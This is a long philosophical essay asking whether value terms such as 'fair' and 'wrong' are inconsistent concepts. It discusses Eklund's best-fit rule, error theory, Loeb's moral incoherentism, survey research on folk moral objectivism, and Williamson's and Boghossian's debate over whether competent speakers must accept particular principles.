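The Moorean argument is weaker for "fair" than for "true". Anyone who asserts that no sentence is true seems to be offering that sentence as true. A philosophical argument would persuade few people to give up the belief that some divisions are fair, but Mackie's position isn't self-defeating in that way.

Eklund's other argument against emptiness is also somewhat weaker here. The liar paradox depends on logical words as well as on "true", so a radical has trouble saying which word is empty. In the town, "equal" and "contributed" cause no problems elsewhere, so it is natural to blame "fair".

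### What could set the weights?

The verdict on the 50 pounds depended on giving F1 more weight than F2. Eklund originally stated the rule as favoring principles that are more "firmly entrenched" or "more fundamental". In *Not so deep inconsistency*, Beall and Priest (2007) ask what that means for the law of non-contradiction, but the question matters just as much for F1.

Beall and Priest argue against treating entrenchment as strength of belief. They give the example of a madman who is utterly convinced that he is a saucepan, although he can see that he isn't saucepan-shaped. If we wanted to make his beliefs consistent, we wouldn't keep the saucepan belief just because he holds it more strongly.

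A principle's weight could instead depend on how rational it is to accept the principle. To find out whether F1 outweighs F2, we would then have to ask which of them people have better reason to accept as a principle about fairness, and that is more or less what Ann and Ben disagree about. Oddly, they would have to settle much of their moral argument before they could use the rule to find out what "fair" refers to.

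Or a principle might be entrenched if giving it up would force people to change many of their other beliefs. This is the most promising suggestion for "fair", because an outsider could investigate it without taking sides. If the town's inheritance customs and children's games are all based on equal shares, and only wages depend on contribution, that is some reason to give F1 more weight. But Beall and Priest point out that people have reasonably abandoned entrenched beliefs, such as the belief that the Earth is stationary, and that many small factors can outweigh one big one. If there were two more principles of weight 1 that only proportional division satisfied, its score would rise to 5, higher than the score for equal division.

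Some philosophers hold that certain principles can't be outweighed. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston attributes to Galen Strawson the view that color words stand for properties whose whole nature visual experience can reveal, and that a property that failed this test wouldn't deserve to be called a color. If the townspeople felt that way about both F1 and F2, nothing would come close enough to satisfying both principles, and "fair" would refer to nothing. Eklund accepts that someone could say the same about the tolerance of vague words.

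We also have to decide which principles to include before weighing them. Every competent speaker is disposed to accept that the world is more than a minute old, and Beall and Priest see no principled reason for leaving that out. Eklund replies that every conceptual role theory faces this problem and that he can borrow any solution to it. He mentions Christopher Peacocke's idea that the relevant inferences are those people find compelling without thinking that they need further justification. That may work for the rules of "true", but it works less well for F1, since people often give reasons why equal shares are fair.

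The weights may also vary from person to person. Suppose Ben gives F1 a weight of 3 and F2 a weight of 2, while Ann does the reverse. If we apply the rule to each of them separately, Ben's word refers to equal division and Ann's to proportional division, so they aren't contradicting each other when they argue. Eklund answers a similar worry by saying that unusual speakers can use a word with its customary meaning because they defer to others. This is a good answer if Ann is the only person in town with her weights, but it doesn't help much if half the town shares them, because then there may be no customary meaning to defer to.

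### Could the best fit be a contradiction?

Beall and Priest, who are dialetheists, add that the best candidate might not be consistent. If "fair" referred to a property that Ann and Ben's split both has and lacks, F1, F2 and F3 could all be true, for a perfect score of 6. To exclude this candidate, we could add the principle that nothing is both fair and not fair. Equal division satisfies that principle, so it would score highest if the principle had a weight of more than 2.

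Eklund thinks people abhor contradictions so much that a contradictory candidate is unlikely to be the right one. Beall and Priest answer that some logics let one accept every instance of the law of non-contradiction along with some contradictions, so their candidate would satisfy that law too. Eklund responds that the meaning of "not" may require instances of the law to be true and never also false. If so, even a dialetheist has to violate some constitutive principle.

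Eklund doesn't claim that this proves dialetheism wrong. He allows that dialetheists could try to show that an inconsistent interpretation fits best. He describes his own view as an account of why the liar paradox arises, which leaves open exactly which sentences are true. Beall and Priest complain that this leaves him "out of the game". Separating these questions seems reasonable, but someone who accepts everything Eklund says about constitutive principles might still have no idea whether Ann and Ben's split was fair.

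One of Beall and Priest's objections to Eklund doesn't apply to value terms. Eklund uses the word "true" to state his rule, and they object that his claims are unclear until he says what he takes truth to be. But one can state the best-fit rule for "fair" without using the word "fair".

### Båve's objection

Båve, in *On Using Inconsistent Expressions*, accepts that "true" is inconsistent but rejects the best-fit rule. He imagines a mathematician who defines τ as the number that meets certain conditions, which later turn out to be inconsistent. If a colleague found a number that met most of the conditions and announced that it was τ, we would tell her to look at the definition again. Similarly, if physicists defined "electrines" as things that meet every condition on a list, and nothing did, they would say that there are no electrines rather than apply the name to whatever met many of the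 conditions.

Båve argues that "electron" still refers despite physicists' mistakes about electrons, because the mistaken principles were only beliefs and didn't define the word. A word's referent must fit the principles that constitute the word's meaning, but it doesn't have to fit people's other beliefs about it. Nothing fits all the constitutive principles for "true", so the word has no referent, and Båve recommends that philosophers stop using it in their theories.

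Eklund's requirement that a referent be close enough suggests a reply. Only a perfect fit satisfies the mathematician's definition, whereas nobody set such a standard for "true" or "fair". Båve doesn't see why it should matter whether a principle became constitutive through an explicit definition or an unspoken convention. But it plausibly does, since the colleague is wrong about τ precisely because the mathematician had said what would count.

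In any case, Båve's objection is less of a threat to "fair" because he distinguishes between absolutely and relatively constitutive principles. A principle is absolutely constitutive of a word if competence with the word always requires a disposition to accept it. It is relatively constitutive if accepting it counts toward competence but a competent speaker can reject it, provided she accepts enough others. He thinks the important principles about electrons are relatively constitutive, and that the referent of "electron" can therefore fail to satisfy some of them. F1 and F2 also seem relatively constitutive, given how much people disagree about fairness.

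If F1 and F2 are only relatively constitutive, "fair" can still refer, and Ben can give up F2 and remain perfectly competent with the word. But it is then harder for inconsistency theorists to say that the meaning of "fair" forces anyone into a contradiction. If competence strictly requires both principles, inconsistency theorists have a stronger case for that claim, but Båve also has a stronger case for saying that "fair" refers to nothing.

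If the best-fit rule survives Båve's objection, a word with inconsistent principles can refer without deference. The town has no expert on fairness to defer to, yet "fair" would still refer to equal division if the weights favor F1. In that case, externalists can't defend deference on the grounds that "fair" would otherwise refer to nothing. They have to show that deference does something best fit can't, such as letting Ann and Ben talk about the same thing when they weigh the principles differently, or allowing the whole town to be wrong about the principle that matters most to them.

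## Which value terms have been called inconsistent, and on what grounds?

The best-fit scores for "fair" depend on the assumption that F1 and F2 are constitutive of the word. We can stipulate this for an invented town, but we need an argument for it when the value terms are real. Philosophers have called several real value terms defective, on quite different grounds. Some of their arguments would show only that a term is empty, or that people have muddled beliefs about it.

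### Scharp's list

In *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, Scharp makes the broadest claim, that most of the concepts philosophers commonly discuss are inconsistent. He names nineteen, including goodness, virtue, justice and beauty as well as truth, knowledge, causation and time. He thinks some of them have subtler defects than truth does, and some cause trouble only in combination with other concepts.

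Scharp can point to the liar paradox as grounds for calling truth inconsistent, but he gives no comparable derivation for goodness, virtue, justice or beauty, and he doesn't say which principles are constitutive of them. Instead he offers a general explanation of why philosophical debates go on for so long. His main example is a debate over, roughly, whether a person who knows something must be able to tell what justifies her belief. According to Scharp, each side assumes some of the constitutive principles of knowledge and uses them to refute the other side, which relies on different ones. He thinks each side is partly right, and that their refutations of each other show only that the principles are jointly inconsistent.

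Ann and Ben's quarrel would fit this pattern. Ben can always refute Ann with F1, she can always refute him with F2, and neither makes progress. But a long deadlock could also arise because the question is hard, or because the people arguing have something to gain, as Ann and Ben do.

The explanation also fits badly with Scharp's own test, on which denying a constitutive principle makes hearers wonder what the speaker means. Philosophers who reject each other's theories of justice usually think their opponents are wrong, and rarely wonder what they mean.

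Scharp comes closest to a worked moral example when he discusses rights. He imagines someone who believes that abortion is normally permissible and infanticide is not, that the same thing is wholly present first as a zygote and later as an infant, and that having rights is an intrinsic property. This person finds it hard to see how a single thing could lack a right to life at one time and have it later. Scharp uses the example to ask whether moral commitments are a good reason to change one's concept of time or of rights, not to prove that the concept of rights is inconsistent. The example wouldn't prove that, because things often change their intrinsic properties, as a kettle does when it heats up, so the beliefs are puzzling together but not contradictory.

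Eklund counts Scharp as a moderate, but Scharp's conclusion here is fairly radical. He says that nothing comes close to satisfying the principles of most philosophical concepts, so there is probably no such thing as justice or virtue for philosophers to study, only the concepts of them. We can't check this without knowing the principles. In the town example, equal division satisfied two of the three principles for "fair", and it isn't obvious that real candidates for justice would do worse.

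### "Boche" and "chaste"

Two other examples are more specific. "Boche" is an old insult for Germans, which the philosopher Michael Dummett discussed in 1973. Deigan (2022), in *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, suggests that its rules might be these:

- B1: "Boche" applies to anyone of German nationality.
- B2: "Boche" does not apply to anyone who is not barbarous.

Suppose that Hans is a gentle German. He is a boche by B1 but not by B2. "Boche" has the same structure as Scharp's "rable", except that one of its rules is descriptive and the other evaluative. To follow both rules without contradiction, a speaker would have to believe that all Germans are barbarous, and people who used the word were already inclined to believe roughly that.

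Deigan also mentions "chaste", an example from Eklund, but gives rules only for "boche". The rules for "chaste" might be that the word applies to people who abstain from sex outside marriage, and that it doesn't apply to anyone whose sexual restraint is not a virtue. These rules conflict if some people's abstinence is not a virtue. Many people today would say there are plenty of such cases, but a traditional Catholic might not. Everyone can agree that some Germans are gentle, whereas calling "chaste" inconsistent on these grounds means taking a side in a moral dispute.

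Philosophers call "boche" and "chaste" thick terms because they describe as well as evaluate. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe little. The type of inconsistency attributed to "boche" and "chaste" requires a descriptive rule, and it is hard to think of one for "good" that every competent speaker accepts. So even if the two thick terms are inconsistent, this gives little support to Scharp's claim about goodness. "Fair" may fall in between, since F1 and F2 each give a descriptive condition for applying or withholding an evaluation.

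Deigan mainly asks whether someone who rejects constitutive principles can still call a concept inconsistent. Herman Cappelen had argued that they can't, because without constitutive rules there are no inconsistent constitutive rules. Deigan replies that a sentence's meaning could have two parts, the possible facts that would make it true and the possible facts that would make it false. For "Hans is a boche", the first part could include Hans's being German and the second his not being barbarous. Both are facts, so the sentence is both true and false. A word could get such a meaning from messy interactions between speakers, without anyone having to accept B1 or B2.

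If this is right, externalists can't rule out inconsistent value terms just by denying that competent speakers must accept certain principles. But the proposal implies that some contradictions are true, as dialetheists believe, and most inconsistency theorists want to avoid that conclusion. Deigan asks why such a concept would be defective if the contradictions it leads to are true.

### A commitment that nothing satisfies

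The best-known claim that moral language is defective is Mackie's error theory, which Richard Joyce has developed more recently. In *Metaethical Revisionism*, Prinzing breaks the argument into three claims: that moral talk commits people to a special kind of reason for action, that there are no such reasons, and that the commitment is non-negotiable, meaning that anyone who gave it up would be changing the subject.

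The reasons in question are categorical, meaning that they hold for a person whatever she wants. By contrast, cookies in the kitchen give you a reason to go there only if you want one. The rule against belching at dinner applies even to people who don't care about manners, but arguably they have no real reason to obey it. In Joyce's example, an unwilling gladiator named Celadus can survive only by throwing sand in his opponent's eyes. The rules of combat apply to him and forbid this, but he has every reason to ignore them. Error theorists think that moral requirements are supposed to have more authority than such rules. If stealing is wrong, then even someone with no interest in morality has a reason not to steal.

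Some error theorists add that moral reasons would have to be irreducible, so that we couldn't explain in other terms what it is for something to count in favor of an act. Joyce has had trouble saying what morality requires beyond categorical reasons, and has called this further requirement "practical oomph".

Prinzing draws a comparison with the concept of God. People could deny that God spoke to Moses on Mount Sinai and still be talking about God, but if they denied that God created the universe, they would probably be talking about something else. Error theorists think that categorical reasons are as central to "wrong" as creation is to "God".

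None of this makes "wrong" contradictory. To see the difference, take two principles:

- W1: If an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want.
- W2: Torturing people for fun is wrong.

If there are no categorical reasons, W1 can still be true, because it applies only if an act is wrong, and perhaps no act is. "Wrong" would then be like "witch", a word with a consistent meaning that applies to nobody. But W2 would be false. So if both were constitutive of "wrong", the word would be inconsistent in Scharp's wide sense, because its principles together would conflict with the facts. Mackie and Joyce need only the commitment in W1, so they can say that nothing is wrong without saying that understanding "wrong" leads anyone into contradiction.

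Under the best-fit rule, if W1 is only one principle among many, "wrong" might refer to a property that satisfies W2 and most other moral principles, much as Lewis thought that something could imperfectly deserve the name "value". To conclude that nothing is wrong, error theorists have to say that W1 is non-negotiable, meaning that no number of other principles can outweigh it.

Prinzing thinks this is almost certainly false. His example is Ivan, who believes that moral facts depend on God's commands and then loses his faith. At first Ivan concludes that there are no moral facts. Later he decides that he was wrong to think that morality depended on God. This seems a sensible change of mind, and Ivan still seems to be talking about morality. An error theorist could reply that Ivan has changed his view of where moral reasons come from but still believes in categorical reasons. A better counterexample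 would be someone who rejects W1 itself. Prinzing mentions that some philosophers deny that moral concepts have any relationship with reasons. Their opponents generally treat them as mistaken about morality, not as talking about something else, so W1 doesn't look non-negotiable.

Some error theorists also doubt that the commitment comes from the concepts. Kalf (2013), in *Moral Error Theory*, defends the theory but calls the standard argument for its first claim highly problematic. On that argument, moral statements conceptually entail that categorical reasons exist, so anyone who grasped the concepts and thought carefully enough could work this out. Kalf thinks error theorists could instead say that moral statements presuppose such reasons, roughly as "Ann has stopped smoking" presupposes that Ann used to smoke. But he recommends a third option, metaphysical entailment. "There is water in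 the glass" metaphysically entails that there is H2O in the glass, although nobody in 1750 could have learned that by thinking about the concept of water.

This would make error theory less dependent on constitutive principles, and an externalist could accept it. It is harder to see how a metaphysical entailment would make the commitment non-negotiable. Someone in 1750 could have denied that water was H2O and still been talking about water. If "wrong" works the same way, a person could deny that there are categorical reasons and still be talking about wrongness, even if wrongness requires them.

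### Loeb's moral incoherentism

Don Loeb's view is closer to an inconsistency theory. He calls it moral incoherentism, and Sayre-McCord, in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, sets it out before replying to it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A theory of what moral words mean has to fit what ordinary people think and say when they use them.
2. No coherent theory fits, because ordinary moral thought contains conflicting commitments.
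3. So people who use moral words aren't really talking about anything.
4. So there are no moral facts of the kind that moral realists believe in.

Loeb allows some idealization in step 1, since ordinary people can be confused, but he thinks a theory that discards nearly everything they think and say is no longer about the same subject. This limit applies both to cognitivists, who hold that moral claims express beliefs that can be true or false, and to non-cognitivists, who hold that they express something else, such as approval. Loeb complains that metaethicists on both sides make claims about what people are doing when they call an act wrong but seldom investigate it systematically.

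Step 2 is a conjecture about what such an investigation would find. Loeb suspects that a cognitivist theory will fit some people's use of moral words and not others', and that at least some people use the words in a way that commits them both to there being objective moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone thinks, and to there being none. A person with both commitments might insist that slavery was wrong even when almost everyone accepted it, and later say that right and wrong depend only on what a society believes. Loeb wants researchers to study people's intuitions and their patterns of thinking and speaking, including commitments they may not be aware of. He doesn't think a questionnaire about metaethics could settle the matter.

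Sayre-McCord points out that "incoherent" could mean two things here. Moral words might express an incoherent concept, like that of a round square, which nothing could satisfy, or people might use them in such a disorderly way that they express no concept at all. The first view is an error theory that puts the error in the concept and not in the world. The second is an unusual form of non-cognitivism, since most non-cognitivists think that moral language has some systematic function. Only the first is an inconsistency theory in the sense that Eklund and Scharp discuss, and even then, step 3 requires the radical view that inconsistent words have no reference.

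### Experiments on moral objectivity

In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested something close to Loeb's conjecture. They gave people moral statements, such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. They told each participant that someone else disagreed with her about a statement, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken, possibly neither of them was mistaken, or she could be mistaken herself. In a separate task they asked whether the statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

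Goodwin and Darley concluded that people treat their core ethical beliefs as largely objective. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, find the results more mixed. Goodwin and Darley took almost 30 percent of the answers in the disagreement task, and almost half in the other task, as signs of subjectivism. Most people treated a claim about bank robbery as objective, but not a claim that stem cell research is permissible. When Wright and other colleagues repeated the study and let participants decide which statements were moral, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5 to 85 percent across statements.

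The questions had flaws. They counted someone who says "I could be mistaken" as a subjectivist, though she may simply be modest. Pölzler and Wright also note that the people who disagreed belonged to the same culture. A cultural relativist, who thinks that moral truth depends on what most people in a culture believe, should also say that one of them is mistaken, so the task would count many cultural relativists as objectivists.

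Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to do better in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. They surveyed 98 people through Amazon's paid-task platform and 74 students at the College of Charleston, then excluded 55 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or answering too fast. They first taught participants to distinguish moral claims from claims about the nature of morality. Participants then chose a theory of moral facts and a metaphor for them, compared morality with other subjects, and interpreted disagreements, among other tasks. Some questions were about morality in general, and others were about particular statements, such as that an equal distribution of wealth is more just than an unequal one.

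The 117 remaining participants mostly rejected objective moral truth. They gave anti-realist answers to 77 percent of the general questions and 89 percent of the particular ones. Among those who had classed the statement about just distributions of wealth as moral, 88 percent of answers about it were anti-realist. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist by the experimenters' standard, and none was consistently realist.

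Yet the same people often seemed to favor different anti-realist theories in different tasks. Two of the general tasks gave these results:

| Position | Choosing a metaphor for moral facts | Interpreting a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, including facts that depend on God | 24% | 14% |
| Cultural relativism | 53% | 19% |
| Individual subjectivism | 19% | 47% |

Fifty-three percent of participants gave the relativist answer in one task and only 19 percent did in the other, so at least a third must have switched away from cultural relativism. This is some of the best evidence for Loeb's conjecture, although these people mostly moved between two ways of denying objectivity rather than between affirming and denying it.

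The high anti-realist figures are less secure. Most tasks offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, and the teaching may have influenced people. When Pölzler and Wright counted cultural relativists as realists, as earlier researchers had, the realist share for disagreements about particular statements rose from 11 to 40 percent. Taken at face value, the answers also imply that 98 percent of people think there is no objective truth about whether it is wrong to refuse to hire someone because of their race, which is hard to believe. In the experiment's favor, a separate study with the same kind of disagreement task found that people mostly gave realist answers about science and anti-realist ones about personal preferences, as one would expect.

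People also differ from one another in whether they treat morality as objective. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely told participants about two characters who disagreed about whether an act was morally bad. People who scored higher on openness to experience gave more relativist answers. Researchers now accept that people are not uniformly objectivist. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) take it as established that laypeople do not consistently treat moral questions as objective.

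### Sayre-McCord's reply

Sayre-McCord mainly objects to step 1. Suppose you are wondering whether God exists, and someone argues that God exists because God is love and mystery, and love and mystery exist. You would reply that this isn't what you were asking. Suppose she then produces excellent evidence that most people these days mean love and mystery by "God". You would have to find another way to express your question when talking to them, but you would have no more reason than before to believe in an all-powerful creator. The evidence also wouldn't show that your original question was confused.

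Sayre-McCord thinks the same is true of "right" and "wrong". If surveys showed that most people use "wrong" to mean "against the rules that society enforces", or use it with no definite meaning, philosophers might need another word, but they could still ask the questions about morality that interested them. On his account, metaethicists try to explain what people, including speakers of other languages, are doing when they genuinely engage in moral thought and talk, and have never tried to explain every use of the word "wrong". Loeb's evidence might show only that fewer people genuinely engage in moral thought and talk than we assumed.

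This could seem to protect any theory from evidence, since a philosopher could say that anyone who doesn't fit her theory isn't engaged in genuine moral talk. Sayre-McCord answers that people with opposing theories largely agree about the central cases, and that a theory which got those cases wrong would fail. But he also says that if people's commitments differ from ours, we have a reason to think they are talking about something else. If Ben rejected F2, Ann could use this to conclude that he wasn't really talking about fairness. How well the reply works depends on whether philosophers draw that conclusion only in unusual cases.

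The example of God is persuasive partly because you know you are asking about an all-powerful creator, so it doesn't matter much what other people mean by the word. But Loeb suspects that a single person, even a philosopher, may have conflicting commitments. If your own question about morality assumed both that moral facts depend on what people think and that they don't, finding a new word for it wouldn't help. Sayre-McCord concedes that the confusion is as likely to be within people as between them, that evidence about other speakers can give us reason to suspect that our own concerns are confused, and that this evidence might eventually support some version of incoherentism.

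### Do conflicting beliefs make a meaning inconsistent?

A better place to attack Loeb's argument is the move from step 2 to step 3. If half the population thought glass was a solid, the other half thought it was a very slow liquid, and some people switched between the two views, it wouldn't follow that "glass" refers to nothing, because those beliefs don't determine what the word means. Loeb needs a reason to think that beliefs about moral objectivity are different.

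Much of the variation in the experiments involves no conflict. Someone can think, without contradicting herself, that the wrongness of murder is objective and that the wrongness of smoking in public places depends on local opinion. Moral language would be untidy but still coherent if moral sentences about different topics turned out to have different kinds of meaning, with some describing objective facts and others not. Pölzler and Wright suspect in their review that this may be so.

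The participants who changed theories between tasks are harder to explain away, but they may not have had settled theories. Pölzler and Wright allow that moral objectivity may be too abstract for most people to have a view about, in which case participants may give whatever answer seems reasonable at the time. Someone might call moral facts "cultural inventions" because she is thinking about where moral rules came from, and then say that both sides of a disagreement are right because she wants to be tolerant. Hopster describes a related criticism, that surveys are bad at uncovering the commitments people would have on reflection, which are usually the ones that interest metaethicists.

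Other results also suggest that these answers don't come from the meanings of moral words. Pölzler and Wright report that people become more objectivist about a moral claim when experimenters lead them to believe that more people agree with it, and that making people feel disgusted has a similar effect. "Wrong" probably doesn't change its meaning when someone feels disgusted, so these findings fit better with the idea that people's opinions about morality are unstable.

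Scharp's test supports the same conclusion. If a friend says that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, you don't wonder what she means by "wrong". If another friend says that morality is just what a culture accepts, you may disagree strongly, but you probably don't wonder what he means either. So on this test neither claim is constitutive of "wrong", and a conflict between them doesn't make the concept inconsistent.

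This doesn't show that moral terms are consistent. Many people never ask whether fairness is objective, but they can hardly avoid deciding how to divide things up. If "fair" is inconsistent, the evidence is more likely to come from rules that guide those decisions, such as F1 and F2, than from what people say about the nature of morality.

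## Must competent speakers accept any particular principles?

Even if everyone in Ann and Ben's town relies on F1 and F2 when dividing things up, it doesn't follow that they must accept these principles to understand "fair". They may simply agree about fairness, as they agree that the sun rises in the east. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argues that, for any principle, someone could reject it and still understand every word in it. If he is right, most inconsistency theories start from a false premise.

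### Experts who reject the obvious

Williamson describes two people who don't accept "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that looks even harder for a competent speaker to reject than "Every vixen is a female fox". Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, retell both stories. Peter is a logician who thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He has also come to believe, after spending too much time online, that there are no vixens, so he doubts that every vixen is a vixen. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague and that sentences containing vague words can lack a truth value, so he doesn't assent either. Their theories are odd, but both men seem to understand "vixen".

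Williamson's other example is a real person, the logician Vann McGee. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from "If A, then B" and A, and it is hard to think of a better candidate for a rule that anyone who understands "if" must follow. In 1985 McGee published what he took to be a counterexample. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

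- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But people had no reason to believe that, since Carter was in second place. Most philosophers think McGee is wrong about modus ponens, but hardly anyone thinks he doesn't understand "if".

We can set out Williamson's argument like this:

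1. If a principle is constitutive of a word, then everyone who fully understands the word accepts the principle, or is at least disposed to accept it.
2. For any word and any principle, someone who learned the word in the normal way could come to reject the principle for theoretical reasons, and could eventually lose even the disposition to accept it.
3. That person could still fully understand the word.
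4. So no principle is constitutive of any word.

Williamson supports step 3 with two ideas. The first is that ordinary views on many points can offset an unusual view on one. Peter's doubt about vixens matters little if he is normal about foxes, females and most uses of "every". The second, from Putnam and Burge, is that what people mean depends on their place in a community of speakers, and belonging to that community requires only enough overlap in use, not agreement on any single sentence.

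Step 3 is easy to believe for "fair". Suppose Ben thinks it over for a year and concludes that F2 is false, because friends who do a job together shouldn't count hours. He still knows exactly what Ann is complaining about and can predict which other divisions she will object to. It would be strange for her to offer to explain the word to him.

### Doubting what sofas are for

Burge's arthritis patient gave up his mistake once a doctor corrected him. In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge describes a man who isn't missing any information that other people could give him. He learned the word "sofa" normally and can pick out sofas as well as anyone. He knows people say sofas are furniture made for sitting on, but he begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects. He admits that people have sat on a few, but thinks that most would collapse under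 a person's weight, and that talk of sitting on them covers up a different practice or rests on a delusion. He proposes experiments to test his suspicions.

He is wrong, and someone could show him by sitting on several sofas. But this would refute him only if he was talking about sofas. Burge then imagines a second community in which the objects that look just like sofas are works of art and would collapse if someone sat on them. A man there with the same history and the same thoughts running through his head would be right, and his word "sofa" wouldn't mean sofa. Both men reject the usual definition, but their words differ in meaning because of what the objects around them are for.

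Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, connects this essay with the question of whether people can rationally doubt not only surprising scientific truths, such as that water is H2O, but also truths that seem to belong to a concept. Burge thinks they can. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, notes that Burge uses the argument to show that even experts can be wrong, and that the resulting externalism is therefore no longer social, since the community's practice doesn't settle the meaning.

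This makes the sofa case a better model for the town than the arthritis case, since everyone there accepts F2 and Ben has no authority to consult. It shows that universal agreement on a principle, even one that people would offer as a definition, needn't make it compulsory. But the case also depends on there being sofas, which people can find and test whatever they believe about them, and Ben can't test fairness that way.

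### Does McGee use "if" the way he says he does?

Eklund can reply to Williamson by distinguishing a person's explicit theory of a word from what guides her use of it. If McGee has only a mistaken theory of "if" and reasons with the word as everyone else does, he is not a counterexample. If the theory has changed how he uses "if", it is no longer obvious that he is fully competent with it. Either his word has changed its meaning, or it keeps the customary meaning only because he defers to other speakers.

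Williamson had already rejected the suggestion about deference, because McGee is an expert on conditionals who publishes in the best journals and doesn't defer to any higher authority about "if". Eklund answers that McGee's expertise isn't directly relevant, because his "if" could still get its customary meaning from his relations to other speakers, even if he knows more about conditionals than any of them. If his word would have meant something slightly different had he always lived alone on an island and used it the way he does now, then he depends on other speakers for its meaning without having noticed.

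Eklund is right that knowing a lot about conditionals is different from being independent of other speakers. The appeal to actual use is convincing for McGee, who objects to modus ponens only when the "then" part of a conditional contains another conditional, and so can use the same "if" as everybody else in everyday situations.

It is less convincing for value terms. When people change their theory of fairness, they usually change what they call fair. Once Ben rejects F2, he will stop calling equal splits unfair when one person has done more work, and he will divide money differently. So Eklund can't say that Ben's rejection of F2 is only a theory. He has to say either that Ben is no longer fully competent with "fair" or that F2 wasn't constitutive of it. Anyone who has persuaded a community to drop a moral principle it took for granted would be in Ben's position, and it seems wrong to say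 that all these people have a shaky grasp of moral words.

Rattan and Wikforss keep the distinction between full and incomplete understanding in a different way. They agree that Williamson's examples are devastating to the view that everyone who understands a word at all must accept certain sentences. But they think full understanding comes from critical reflection on one's concepts and has nothing to do with being an expert to whom others defer. So a whole profession might understand a concept incompletely and still make progress. That sounds right for fairness, which people have discussed for a very long time and still haven't settled.

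Inconsistency theorists can't simply borrow this account, because it connects full understanding with accepting conceptual truths, and F1 and F2 can't both be true. It is also unclear what full understanding adds. Rattan quotes the philosopher Kent Bach, who says he has no idea what understanding a concept involves beyond possessing it. In her earlier paper, Wikforss also doubted that Williamson's experts understand anything incompletely, since they disagree with the rest of us on isolated points that we can make sense of.

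### Boghossian's Vanna

Paul Boghossian has long defended the link between understanding and acceptance. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), he focuses on the word "and". From "Mary ate the apple and the pear" we can infer "Mary ate the apple". Boghossian thinks that mastering "and" involves finding this inference primitively compelling, meaning that it strikes you as right when you consider it, without drawing on anything else you believe.

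Boghossian imagines Vanna, an expert who comes to think that the rule fails in some remote area such as quantum mechanics. She stops accepting it and eventually loses even the disposition to accept it. Williamson would count her as a counterexample, but Boghossian says she could have lost the disposition in two ways. If the rule still seems right to her on its own, and she rejects it only because of her theory, then she still finds it primitively compelling and is no counterexample. If she now sees nothing in it whatever, and can't imagine why anyone believes it except through social indoctrination, then it isn't clear that she still has our concept of "and", even though she is an expert. Boghossian says it is no insult to Einstein to point out that "simultaneous" expresses a new concept in special relativity.

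Boghossian also proposes a test. If Vanna's sophisticated theory isn't what persuades us that she understands "and", we should be able to describe a child who learns the word for the first time, never finds the inference at all compelling, and still plainly masters the word. He doubts that anyone can describe such a child.

Williamson replies that Vanna could still remember finding the inference compelling, and could discuss it fluently with people who do. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he compares her to a mathematics student who gradually stops feeling tempted by a certain mistake without losing a concept. Boghossian thinks that appealing to what Vanna can still think and discuss begs the question, since they disagree about whether her thoughts still involve "and". I find it hard to choose between them in the case of "and", because it is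 very difficult to imagine a person who felt no pull toward such a simple inference.

Boghossian's account would suit an inconsistency theorist well. F1 and F2 could each seem right to people in the town when considered alone, even after they have concluded from the garden that at least one is false. This explains how someone can reject a constitutive principle and still be influenced by it, which is what working through the liar paradox feels like. But Boghossian wants our understanding of a word to justify us in believing its principles, and that is awkward for a word whose principles conflict.

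The account has a more serious problem when applied to value terms. Williamson also compares Vanna to someone who has painfully freed herself from the prejudices of the bigoted community she grew up in. A woman might be raised to find it self-evident, without any argument, that it is unfair to pay a servant as much as a butler's son, and years later no longer find it so. We wouldn't say that she has lost the concept of fairness or acquired a neighboring one. Boghossian could answer that this principle was never constitutive, but then being primitively compelling isn't enough to show that a principle is constitutive, and we need another way to tell that F2 is.

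F1 and F2 also do badly on the test with the child. We can easily describe a girl whose parents always gave more pudding to whoever had done more chores, and who never saw why equal shares as such should be fair. She could still argue about fairness with her friends from her first day at school.

### Enough principles, but none in particular

Paolo Casalegno tried to provide the kind of example that Boghossian asks for. He imagined Mary, whose disability prevents her from making any inferences. She can still look at a table and correctly say "The box is red and the book is blue", so she seems to know what "and" means. Boghossian doubts that she has fully mastered the word, but he allows that there may be several ways to master a concept. Perhaps anyone who understands a word must accept at least one of several clusters of principles, but no particular one.

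Wikforss develops a similar view. She agrees with Williamson that there is no sentence a speaker must accept to understand a word, but she points out that his examples always include an explanation for the speaker's strange opinion. Someone who says that a neighbor's three-year-old is an adult might believe that polluted water has slowed the child's growth. If the speaker had no explanation, and his related opinions were just as strange, we would stop crediting him with understanding "adult". Burge also recognized a limit. A man who sincerely says that he drank orangutans for breakfast probably means orange juice by "orangutans", and it would be uncharitable to insist otherwise. So on Wikforss's view, understanding a word does require accepting some things, but only enough for us to make sense of the speaker as someone with a reasonable set of beliefs about the subject.

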